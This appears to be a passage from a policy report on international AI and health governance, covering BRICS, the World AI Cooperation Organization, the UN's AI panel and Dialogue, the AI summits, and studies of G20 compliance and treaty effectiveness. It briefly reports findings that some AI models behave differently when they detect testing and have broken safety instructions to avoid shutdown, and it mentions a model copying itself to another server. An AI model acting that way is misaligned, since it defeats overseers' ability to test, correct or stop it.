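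| Poorer countries | Investment in their own AI capacity | No specific guardrail |

Ramaphosa could not propose this in the G20 that year because the United States had excluded South Africa. BRICS gave him an audience that included China, but a mechanism that only BRICS members accepted could not evaluate American models before release. Britain and South Africa would have a better chance of getting the United States and China to listen if they worked together in the G20 in 2027. Burnham's version would probably also appeal to more developing countries if it included Ramaphosa's request for investment.

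President Xi focused on industry. At the main session he proposed an initiative on using AI for "new industrialisation", according to Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026). The next day, after the leaders had adopted their declaration, he made five more proposals. The first was a BRICS open-source AI community, with cooperation on large language models and training programmes, according to Raj's *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (2026). Euronews calls it a "zone" in the headline of *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026).

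Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, so the plan would suit them as well as countries that cannot afford to train their own. But those countries would still depend on China for the next version. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese government was considering restrictions on Chinese models at the time.

India is wary of depending on either the United States or China. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) contrasts Xi's offer with the path between Washington and Beijing that India proposed at its AI summit earlier in the year. At the BRICS summit, Prime Minister Modi asked for equal participation in making rules for AI and biotechnology. China can put its plan on the agenda when it hosts BRICS in 2027, but it needs India's agreement to make the plan a joint project.

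### Why a small group defers to the UN

The eleven BRICS countries published their own guidelines on AI, which declare that the UN should be in charge. One explanation for issuing separate guidelines is that BRICS works as a caucus, where members settle a common position before negotiating with everyone else. The last paragraph of the Rio statement supports this, because in it the leaders promised to seek a common position, to help put the UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI into operation, and to coordinate in other forums. The habit is also older than their interest in AI. BRICS's *Kazan Declaration* (2024) has "Strengthening Multilateralism" in its title.

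It is harder to show that the caucus changed anything. The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue seven weeks after the Rio summit, but both came from the Pact for the Future, so BRICS can claim little credit.

The other explanation is that members want influence they cannot get in Western forums. None of them belonged to the OECD when it wrote its AI principles, or to the G7 when it wrote its AI code of conduct. In a July 2026 report on AI cooperation among the BRICS countries, Jiang Tianjiao and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai discuss three motives: developing industry, gaining global influence, and escaping developed countries' technological restrictions and monopoly on rule-making. The report presents a Chinese view, but scientists from across the group share some of its concerns. The BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) complained that AI capability was concentrated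 in a few countries and companies.

The two explanations are compatible. Developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly, so BRICS members have more influence there than in any forum run by the G7. They also give up little by supporting the UN if it cannot override their national rules. How they act when they can create their own institution, as China did in 2026, is a better test of their commitment.

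### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China first proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, less than three weeks after the Rio summit. The proposal did not receive formal approval that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization has its headquarters.

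Ten of the World AI Cooperation Organization's founders are African and twelve are Asian. The founders include at least five BRICS members: China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia. The BRICS partners Belarus, Cuba and Kazakhstan also signed, as did countries outside BRICS such as Pakistan, Laos and Cameroon. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Serbia and Venezuela as signatories. The United States did not join, and India probably did not either, since the press did not name it among the founders.

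WAICO is therefore not a BRICS body, and Caixin Global (2026) describes it as operating outside the UN system too. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This aim could cover anything from training courses to joint tests of dangerous models, but it does not give WAICO the power to inspect a model or order a developer to change one.

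The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had launched in 2023. He also said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. His presence makes it harder to describe WAICO as a rival to the UN. Still, at least five of WAICO's founders had warned a year earlier, at the summit Brazil chaired in Rio, against duplicating AI governance.

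WAICO could give AI work the permanent base that BRICS lacks. Its usefulness against catastrophic risk will depend largely on whether Chinese developers let it test their models. Publishing those tests for everyone would do more good than writing another set of principles.

China also runs a smaller body, the China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Centre, which Xi presented to the other leaders at Kazan in 2024. It works mainly on industrial cooperation and training. As with the open-source community, China offers the centre for other members to use and decides how much to put into it.

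### Vaccines and diseases of poverty

BRICS has a longer record on disease than on AI. In late 2018, BRICS leaders meeting on the sidelines of the G20 summit in Buenos Aires counted the "establishment" of a joint vaccine research centre among that year's achievements. But the centre did not open until March 2022, after COVID-19 had been spreading for more than two years, and then only as an online network of existing national institutions. China, India and Russia had by then produced vaccines separately.

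The centre might still help researchers share results before another pandemic, but it has no stock of vaccines and cannot make a member export any. The WHO's Pandemic Agreement is still poorer countries' best hope of securing doses.

At Rio, BRICS (2025) endorsed the launch of a partnership to eliminate socially determined diseases, which persist mainly because of poverty, such as tuberculosis. This is a good choice because several members have many cases and can learn from one another's programmes. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so the partnership could save many lives without doing much about the risk of a sudden global catastrophe.

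### What enlargement did to consensus

BRICS had five members until 2024 and now has eleven on the usual count. If each member independently had a 98 percent chance of accepting a text, this growth would reduce the chance of consensus only from 90 to 80 percent. But new members can bring disputes. If two of the eleven were on opposite sides of a war and had only a 50 percent chance of agreeing on wording, the chance of consensus would fall to 42 percent.

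The foreign ministers' meetings fit that pattern. Their April 2025 meeting in Rio ended with only a chair's statement, reportedly because Egypt and Ethiopia, which had joined BRICS the year before, would not accept language favouring South Africa for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. In May 2026 the ministers again issued no joint declaration, this time because they disagreed over the Middle East. Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026) described India's document as optimistic, although India acknowledged in the document that "some members" had different views. The ministers reaffirmed their commitment to consensus in the opening paragraph of BRICS's *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document* (2026).

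Leaders have done better than their ministers, producing declarations at both summits. Neither of the ministers' failed texts broke down over AI or health, but a single disagreement can block an entire general declaration. Brazil avoided this problem in 2025 by giving AI a separate statement. China could do the same in 2027, though the members hardest to reconcile on AI would be China and India, both founding members.

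### O'Neill's criticism and the reply

Jim O'Neill, the economist who coined the term "BRIC", has become one of the group's best-known critics. Around the time of the 2024 Kazan summit, he argued that BRICS produced little beyond symbolism and rhetoric. He thinks rivalry between China and India holds it back, and that global problems need a forum that also includes the United States and Europe, such as a stronger G20.

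Defenders of BRICS usually point to its financial institutions. In a speech published by the Embassy of India in Kathmandu, an Indian official said that the New Development Bank and the Contingent Reserve Arrangement showed that BRICS could create "credible alternatives". Saha and Sharma, in *India's BRICS Chairship 2026*, describe progress since 2021 in areas from the economy to security. Yuan, a contributor to the Fudan report, emphasises that the members now work together on many subjects, from trade and finance to health and education.

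The bank is a good answer to O'Neill because it had approved about $40 billion in loans by 2025. The reserve arrangement is a weaker answer. Members agreed in 2014 to make $100 billion available to one another in a currency crisis, but none has ever drawn on it, even during the pandemic. The number of subjects is not a strong defence either, as the G20's experience with its many working groups suggests.

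O'Neill's criticism of BRICS has so far been mostly right on AI and pandemics. BRICS has helped its members state what they want, but it has not made a dangerous model or virus noticeably easier to control. Modi seems to accept part of the criticism. According to The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026), he told the other leaders that initiatives lose momentum when the presidency changes each year. He proposed a digital record of every decision, listing who is responsible, the deadline and the progress made. The record would require few resources, and Ramaphosa's proposal on AI would be a good candidate for it if the members adopt the proposal.

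## Artificial intelligence at the UN and at summits open to more states

The UN's work on AI is open to every member state but binds neither states nor companies. Its two main parts are a scientific panel, which reports on what researchers know, and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss how to respond. During the same years, a separate series of AI summits grew from 28 countries to 87, which makes it a good test of what happens to a small group's promises when it admits more members.

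### What the panel and the Dialogue may do

The UN General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. More than 2,600 people answered the secretary-general's call for applications, according to the United Nations (2026), and he proposed a list of 40 for the Assembly to approve. No more than two members could share a nationality or affiliation, and all had to declare conflicts of interest. The United States and China each have two members.

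The panel writes one main report a year, and shorter briefs when it sees a need. Its reports have to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the scientists can tell governments that safeguards are failing but not which law to pass. They review existing research, and they depend on what developers and outside researchers choose to publish because the resolution gives them no right to test a model or demand a company's records.

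The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the topics and write a summary afterwards.

Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI. An early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned this limit only in passing. By the draft of 17 July, diplomats had extended it to everything the two bodies do, and the Assembly kept that wording.

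The panel has since decided that the limit also excludes military chemical and biological misuse. It can study whether a chatbot might help a terrorist make a virus, but apparently not whether AI might help a state's weapons programme do the same. It also cannot study AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Governments discuss military AI elsewhere at the UN, but a panel that cannot connect military and civilian AI will give an incomplete account of how AI could cause a global catastrophe.

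### How states voted

| Step | Date | How states decided | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to create both bodies, in the Pact for the Future | September 2024 | Without a vote | Let it pass |
| Resolution 79/325 | 26 August 2025 | Without a vote | Let it pass |
| Launch of the Dialogue in New York | 25 September 2025 | No decision needed | Voiced opposition the day before |
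| Appointment of the panel | 12 February 2026 | 117 in favour, 2 against, 2 abstentions | Asked for the vote and opposed the list |
| First full Dialogue, in Geneva | 6 and 7 July 2026 | No decision needed | Sent an adviser to speak |

President Trump was already in office when the resolution passed in August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that, at the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against. It could easily have done the same with the AI text. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* dates open US opposition to a Security Council debate a month later.

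By February 2026 the American representative was calling the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay voted with the United States. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined an EU statement welcoming the panel. Ukraine also supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian member, citing his links to a state-owned bank. Another 72 countries cast no vote.

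The United States is open to some cooperation on AI. In June 2026 a State Department official opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Such coordination might include governments warning one another about AI-assisted cyberattacks. Warnings about a model that has shown dangerous behaviour only in a laboratory would be harder to include.

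### The panel's preliminary report

The panel's members first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report found that AI was improving faster than people could measure or govern it. It cited a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. It also described how Anthropic's Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

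The panel found that companies largely design the safety tests they apply to their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently. In laboratory experiments, systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel concluded that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but little evidence about which work.

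The members wrote that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gave no probability. They found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed for biological weapons, but that the size of the danger and the conditions for an intentional pandemic are poorly understood. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, put the risk more strongly than the report did. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), he warned that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

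This leaves governments with what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. They may regulate the wrong thing if they act now, but if they wait for clear evidence, it may come too late to help. The dilemma is more serious for some measures than for others. Requiring companies to report serious incidents does little harm if the danger turns out to be small, and it produces the evidence governments lack. A ban on a type of model is much harder to justify in advance.

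Very little of this was new to specialists. The panel relied repeatedly on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which Bengio also chairs, including for the evidence dilemma. The range of people behind the text was new, with scientists from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and India among those who put their names to a text about AI systems escaping control. The members claim only "broad consensus", and none has to agree with every point, but the governments of those countries have never agreed on anything comparable.

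The report also covers health, schools, jobs, languages and child safety, so severe risks take up a fairly small part of it. The briefs the panel has mentioned so far are on subjects such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. A brief on loss of control would be more useful to a government deciding whether to support Britain's proposed Manchester Compact.

### Two days in Geneva

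Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts total attendance at over 3,000 people, including more than 60 ministers. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes an American "absence", but that is accurate only for senior officials.

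The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified four points on which views were converging. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital office, lists them:

- AI has great promise for development, if its opportunities are weighed against its risks and countries build the capacity to use it.
- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
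- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be considered at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring people together.

These are things hardly any government would dispute, and none of them deals with catastrophic harm, even though the panel had presented its report on the first day. The consultations before the meeting help explain the omission. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Putting capacity first is reasonable for a country with no frontier developer to regulate.

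Even in the session on safety, the opening speakers concentrated on making national rules compatible. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript, includes an example of mismatched rules from a speaker for the Indian company Infosys. In one international standard, transparency means that people can explain how a model reached its result. Under the EU's AI Act it means that the company can produce evidence such as system logs, so a company could meet one requirement and fail the other.

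Costa Rica proposed agreeing on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the next Dialogue. This would also help with severe risks, because two governments can't usefully promise to warn each other about serious incidents if one counts only injuries and the other also counts a model that copied itself onto another server.

Governments did not negotiate the co-chairs' summary. Like the chair's statements that BRICS has used, it did not require consensus or commit any country to anything, so ministers can ignore the parts they dislike.

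The next Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because the resolution also requires them to consult governments and get them to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Assembly may then decide the future of both bodies in its session starting in September 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the annex to the Pact that first promised them. The resolution calls the Dialogue annual but sets venues only for 2026 and 2027. Some experts at a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise took this to mean that only one more meeting was certain.

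### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits began outside the UN. Britain invited a limited group of countries to Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the safety of frontier AI, and later hosts invited many more.

| Summit | Endorsed the main text | Who declined | What the text contained on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No participating government | Possible "catastrophic" harm, with concern about biotechnology, cyberattacks and loss of control |
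| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Help with chemical or biological weapons, models evading human oversight, and a plan to define thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | The United States and the United Kingdom | General support for safety, but nothing on catastrophic harm |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | No leading AI power | Nothing; neither "risk" nor "safety" appears |

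The Seoul text was the most useful of the four. Ministers described which abilities would make a model dangerous and planned to set thresholds, before the Paris summit, for when such a risk became severe. Governments did not agree on any thresholds at Paris. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, separately promised at Seoul to publish their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Several developers have since held back models on this basis. But as the UN panel found, companies still define the thresholds themselves, with no standard method and no outside verification.

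In Paris, the countries that signed the summit text praised the two earlier summits but singled out AI's risks to reliable information. Britain refused to sign, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled with approval that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

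Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, led the American delegation to New Delhi a year later. He announced there that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States did sign the declaration, although Common Dreams had inferred that it would not.

That is less surprising given the text of the declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026), which uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The countries "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses and a set of shared technical tools for trustworthy AI. None of this conflicts with American policy, and China and Britain could sign it just as easily.

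### Whether growth weakened the texts

The simplest explanation is that getting more countries to sign required weaker promises. India wanted a long list of signatories. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that officials were "just trying to maximize the number" and hoped to pass 80, Common Dreams reported. The National counted 86 countries when India announced the declaration, and one more joined later. That aim gave India a strong reason to remove any sentence that might deter a government from signing.

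The number of states involved also mattered before American politics changed. In March 2024, between the first two summits, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the Biden administration had drafted. All 193 members accepted it without a vote, but it concentrated on development and did not mention catastrophic harm. The same administration also pressed for safety at the smaller summits, which went further. It signed the Bletchley text a few months before the resolution and the Seoul text two months after it.

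But a group's size does not explain everything. Bletchley and Seoul had almost the same number of endorsers, yet the Seoul text was more specific. China's absence may have made that easier. The G7 has not grown, yet its leaders' text on AI at Evian in 2026 was much weaker on severe risks, including loss of control, than their Hiroshima code of 2023.

The hosts' choices also mattered. France called its meeting an "Action" summit and planned a broader agenda before Trump won the November 2024 election. India called its meeting an "Impact" summit and emphasised access for developing countries. Many of the new participants wanted this, so for them the later texts were an improvement.

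Politics therefore probably did more than the growing number of participants to push severe risk off the summits' agenda after 2024, although that growth would have made a text like Seoul's difficult to agree anyway. A smaller summit today would not bring the subject back unless the United States wanted it back. Switzerland, the host in 2027, could test this by keeping the declaration open to all participants and inviting the countries with frontier developers to agree on a second, narrower text about dangerous capabilities. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028.

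### Speed, power and evidence

In a September 2025 speech published by the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres called the UN's progress "agile" because it had gone from the Compact to the launch of the Dialogue in a year. This was quick by the UN's standards, but the panel did not publish anything until July 2026, about 21 months after the Compact. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubled every four to seven months, it grew between 8 and 38 times over those 21 months. At that rate, even a yearly report would have to cover systems that could handle tasks three to eight times as long as the systems in the previous report could.

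Aneja and Gupta make the more basic objection that researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms that delegates discussed in Geneva, and that the UN has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They want the UN to work towards mandatory disclosure by companies and enforceable limits on what companies may do. These measures would help, but the countries where the companies are based would have to accept them, and the United States will not accept even the panel.

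Supporters of the UN route have modest expectations of it. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports that diplomats and experts who met in February 2026 valued the UN as the only forum where every country has an equal seat. They saw the panel's main job as supplying evidence that all countries could use. Most governments have nobody who can judge a frontier model, and according to figures the panel cites, 118 countries take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Officials in these countries have good reason to distrust safety claims from an American company or a Chinese ministry, and can now consult a panel that neither controls.

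A small group produced a serious evidence base on AI before the UN did, so the UN is not the only body that could provide one. The *International AI Safety Report* came out of the Bletchley Park summit, and its first version appeared about six months later. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. The UN panel borrowed from the report. The General Assembly added a wider membership and a formal appointment that 117 countries voted for, which should make it harder for those countries' governments to dismiss the panel's findings as a rich countries' project.

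The panel also has an advantage over the UN's climate panel, whose member governments approve the summary of each major report line by line. The AI scientists do not need that approval, so they could write about catastrophic outcomes five months after governments in New Delhi had avoided the word "risk". Their independence would be more convincing if they published their rules for handling evidence and disagreement, as Britain asked when the Assembly appointed them. They also described a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for regular talks between developers and governments. That may be right, but it reads like a policy recommendation, which the report is not supposed to make, and it favours the UN, to which the panel belongs.

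The UN panel's greatest weakness is its lack of access to models. National institutes such as Britain's can test some models before release, under agreements with the companies, but the panel can only read what the institutes publish. Without giving the UN any new power, governments could improve the panel's reports by telling their institutes to share more results with it. They could also use the consultations before the New York meeting to agree on what counts as a serious AI incident. If they agreed by May 2027, Britain would have a definition ready for the G20 six months later, and most of the countries outside the G20 would have had a say in it.

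## Whether members keep their promises: compliance scores and treaty studies

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 3,656 promises made by G20 leaders between 2008 and 2024. It checks a small share of them after each summit and puts average compliance at 71 percent. The largest study of treaties found that most had no measurable effect. These findings don't show that informal promises work better than international law, because the first measures compliance and the second measures effects.

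### How the Toronto scores work

The group's latest full assessment covers the Rio de Janeiro summit of November 2024. According to the *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025), the researchers selected 13 of the 174 promises they found in the leaders' declaration. They wanted to cover the main subjects and the host's priorities, and they needed promises that they could measure and that governments could at least partly keep within a year.

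Analysts search public sources for what each member did over the following months. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. They then convert the average score, S, to a percentage with the formula P = 50 × (S + 1).

Suppose the G20 promised that every member would name an office to receive reports of serious AI incidents. Of 20 members, 11 name one (+1 each), 6 are still drafting the rules (0) and 3 do nothing (−1 each). The scores add up to 8, so the average is +0.40 and the percentage is 50 × 1.40, or 70 percent, although only 55 percent of the members have done what they promised. The result would also be 70 percent if 8 members complied and 12 were halfway there, or if 14 complied and 6 refused.

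The real average for Rio was also 70 percent. In Wu and Kaur's table, 135 of the 272 individual scores are for full compliance, 112 for partial compliance and 25 for failure, so members fully kept their promises about half the time.

More than 120 analysts worked on the Rio report. The group relies heavily on students, and one of the report's editors was in his fourth year at the university in 2026, according to G7 Research Group's *G7 France*. That is a limited concern, because anyone can check the evidence in the full 1,554-page report. But the line between partial and full compliance is a matter of judgement. If the analysts had counted a quarter of the partial scores as full ones, the average would have risen by about five points.

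### Scores by subject

Kirton, who directs the group, gives averages by subject in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (2026). His figures come from 447 assessed promises, about 12 percent of the total.

| Subject | Average compliance | Promises made, 2008–2024 | Promises assessed | Latest summit included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic policy | 81% | 530 | 40 | 2023 |
| Digital technology, including AI | 75% | 150 | 19 | 2021 |
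| Health | 70% | 177 | 32 | 2021 |
| Climate change | 70% | 180 | 55 | 2020 |
| Trade and investment | 67% | 213 | 30 | 2022 |
| Crime and corruption | 60% | 148 | 16 | 2021 |
| All subjects | 71% | 3,656 | 447 | |

The figures for health and climate are several years old. At Rio, the one health promise assessed scored 83 percent, and the one on cutting greenhouse gas emissions scored 67 percent. The overall average also depends on the method. A simple average of the scores for all 19 summits, which gives each summit equal weight however many promises the group assessed, is about 76 percent.

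There is no separate G20 compliance average for AI. The G7's technology scores come closer, because more than 85 percent of its technology promises in 2024 were about AI, according to Scott in *G7 France*. G7 members scored 94 percent on those 2024 promises, compared with 74 percent for all the technology promises assessed since 1975, according to the G7 Research Group.

The five original BRICS countries averaged 70 percent on the Rio promises, the same as the G20 as a whole. In an early assessment of the promises made at the G20's emergency COVID-19 summit in 2020, the G20 Research Group gave BRICS members 62 percent and the whole G20 72 percent. These scores cover only G20 promises, and BRICS countries may treat the promises they make to each other differently.

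The biggest recent change was in the United States' score, which dropped from 94 percent on the promises of the 2023 New Delhi summit, when Joe Biden was president, to 27 percent on those of Rio, most of which Donald Trump's government had to carry out. The two sets of promises differed, but that can hardly explain such a large drop. G20 promises apparently do little to restrain a new government that dislikes them.

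### What a high score can hide

The London summit of 2009 is usually considered the G20's greatest success, yet its compliance score was 62 percent, tied with Pittsburgh later that year for the lowest of any summit. Hamburg in 2017 had the highest, at 87 percent. London's score doesn't match its reputation partly because the researchers assessed very few of its promises, and partly because every assessed promise counts equally, so a promise to hold more talks counts as much as one to rescue the world economy.

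Some promises are very easy to keep. At New Delhi the leaders promised to promote "international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI", which a government could arguably do by sending officials to a conference. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) assessed this promise. At Rio, members scored 86 percent on speeding up cooperation to reduce disaster risk, their second-best result. But when South Africa surveyed them the following year, they generally thought the G20 had achieved little on that subject.

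George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because they mostly agree to things they would have done anyway. Asking more of them would give them more reason to cheat, so demanding agreements need stronger enforcement. A high compliance score could therefore mean that the negotiators chose easy commitments.

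To tell whether a summit changed anything, researchers have to estimate what governments would have done without it. For example, if 70 percent of G20 members pass a biosecurity law after promising to do so, and 60 percent of similar countries outside the G20 pass one in the same period, the promise accounts for at most about ten percentage points. It may account for less if the G20 members were already more interested in biosecurity. The Toronto scores have no such comparison group.

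Kirton looks for what makes compliance more likely. He finds that subjects with many promises tend to score well, and that macroeconomic policy has the most promises and the highest score. Repeating a promise may put pressure on governments to keep it, but governments may also make more promises about policies they already intend to carry out. A correlation between subjects is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

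*Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* comes closer to isolating the effect of a non-binding text. The code, which the WHO's members adopted in 2010, asks rich countries not to recruit doctors and nurses from countries that are short of them. Researchers asked people familiar with recruitment in four rich countries whether anything had changed as a direct result. Most reported no significant change in policy or regulation after eleven months, and the results were similar after four years. Interviews are weaker evidence than a comparison group, since people may not know why a policy changed, but these interviews suggest that a promise made by all the WHO's members can be as ineffective as one made by the G20.

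Compliance also doesn't guarantee that the problem improves, and trade gives some reason to doubt that it does. Members have averaged 67 percent on their trade promises, but the WTO's *Trade-facilitating measures help offset rise in new G20 trade restrictions* (2026) reports that the stock of tariff increases and other restrictions in G20 economies has reached a record level. The two findings don't contradict each other, because most of the trade scores are from earlier years, but the WTO finding is more useful to anyone worried about protectionism.

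The scores also suit catastrophic risk poorly because the researchers choose promises that governments can start to keep within a year. This favours promises to publish a plan over promises to maintain a vaccine factory for twenty years. The G20 rarely checks compliance itself. The G20 Research Group found that very few of the promises made at Johannesburg in 2025 require members to monitor and report on their actions.

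### Why governments choose informal organisations

In *Organization without delegation*, Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal (2013) offer an explanation for why governments keep making G20 promises if those promises are so weak. They call bodies such as the G20, the G7 and BRICS, which have no treaty or independent secretariat, "informal intergovernmental organisations".

Vabulas and Snidal argue that governments choose informal organisations when they want to move quickly, keep their options open and control what information they share. An informal organisation takes little effort to set up and suits a crisis in which nobody yet knows what will work. A formal one takes more effort to set up but saves work later, because its staff can handle routine tasks and governments don't have to renegotiate everything at each meeting. It is also better at holding governments to commitments they may later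 want to escape.

This fits both the G20's quick response to the 2008 crisis and the Pandemic Fund's need for a permanent base at the World Bank. Vabulas and Snidal explain why governments choose informal organisations, but do not show how well those organisations perform.

### The PNAS study of treaties

Treaties should be harder to ignore, since governments accept them as law. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues summarized their findings on treaties in the title of a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The team spent ten years on the work, according to Hoffman's account published by Democracy Without Borders. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records, found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects quantitatively, and combined the results of the 82 better-quality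 ones.

The original studies measured outcomes ranging from trade to torture, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose one study finds that a treaty cut pollution by 10 percent, with a standard error of 10, and another finds that a treaty raised trade by 1 percent, with a standard error of 0.25. Their Z-statistics are 1 and 4, so the trade treaty scores higher even though its percentage effect is ten times smaller. The conversion lets researchers compare results on pollution and trade, but a Z-statistic mainly reflects how clearly a study detected an effect.

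Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises the findings for policymakers. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies linked to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them. Some of the apparent harm could also arise because monitors have applied stricter standards over time, which can make a country look worse after it joins.

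Economists have long disagreed even about the result for trade. Their estimates of how much joining the WTO increases a country's trade vary with the countries and statistical methods they choose.

Outside trade and finance, the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This supports the argument made by Downs and his colleagues, and it is discouraging for voluntary schemes such as the G7's published AI reports, which rely on transparency alone. It also suggests that treaties like the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade with countries that haven't joined, are more likely to work.

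Poirier and Hoffman go too far in concluding that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. A study can miss an effect that exists, particularly when nearly every country has joined a treaty and few are left to compare the members with. The treaties that matter most for catastrophic risk, such as the NPT, are therefore among the hardest to evaluate. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* gives a more hopeful account of weaker rules, citing research in which various mechanisms secured compliance even with "soft" international law.

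### Whether smaller forums made better treaties

The PNAS study also has some evidence on group size. Treaties negotiated through economic bodies such as the OECD and the WTO had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Effects tended to shrink as the negotiating forum grew. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that governments weaken a text when they have to accommodate more positions by consensus. The study's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already proposed comparing laws that bind a small group with UN laws that may bind nearly 200 states, which makes the pattern less likely to be a chance finding.

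But the OECD and the WTO mostly deal with economic matters, the one area where treaties worked. Their treaties may have succeeded because of the subject, since a country that breaks a trade deal can lose access to a market. The WTO is also not a small group. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to compare small and large groups that negotiated treaties on the same subject with similar enforcement, and few such pairs exist.

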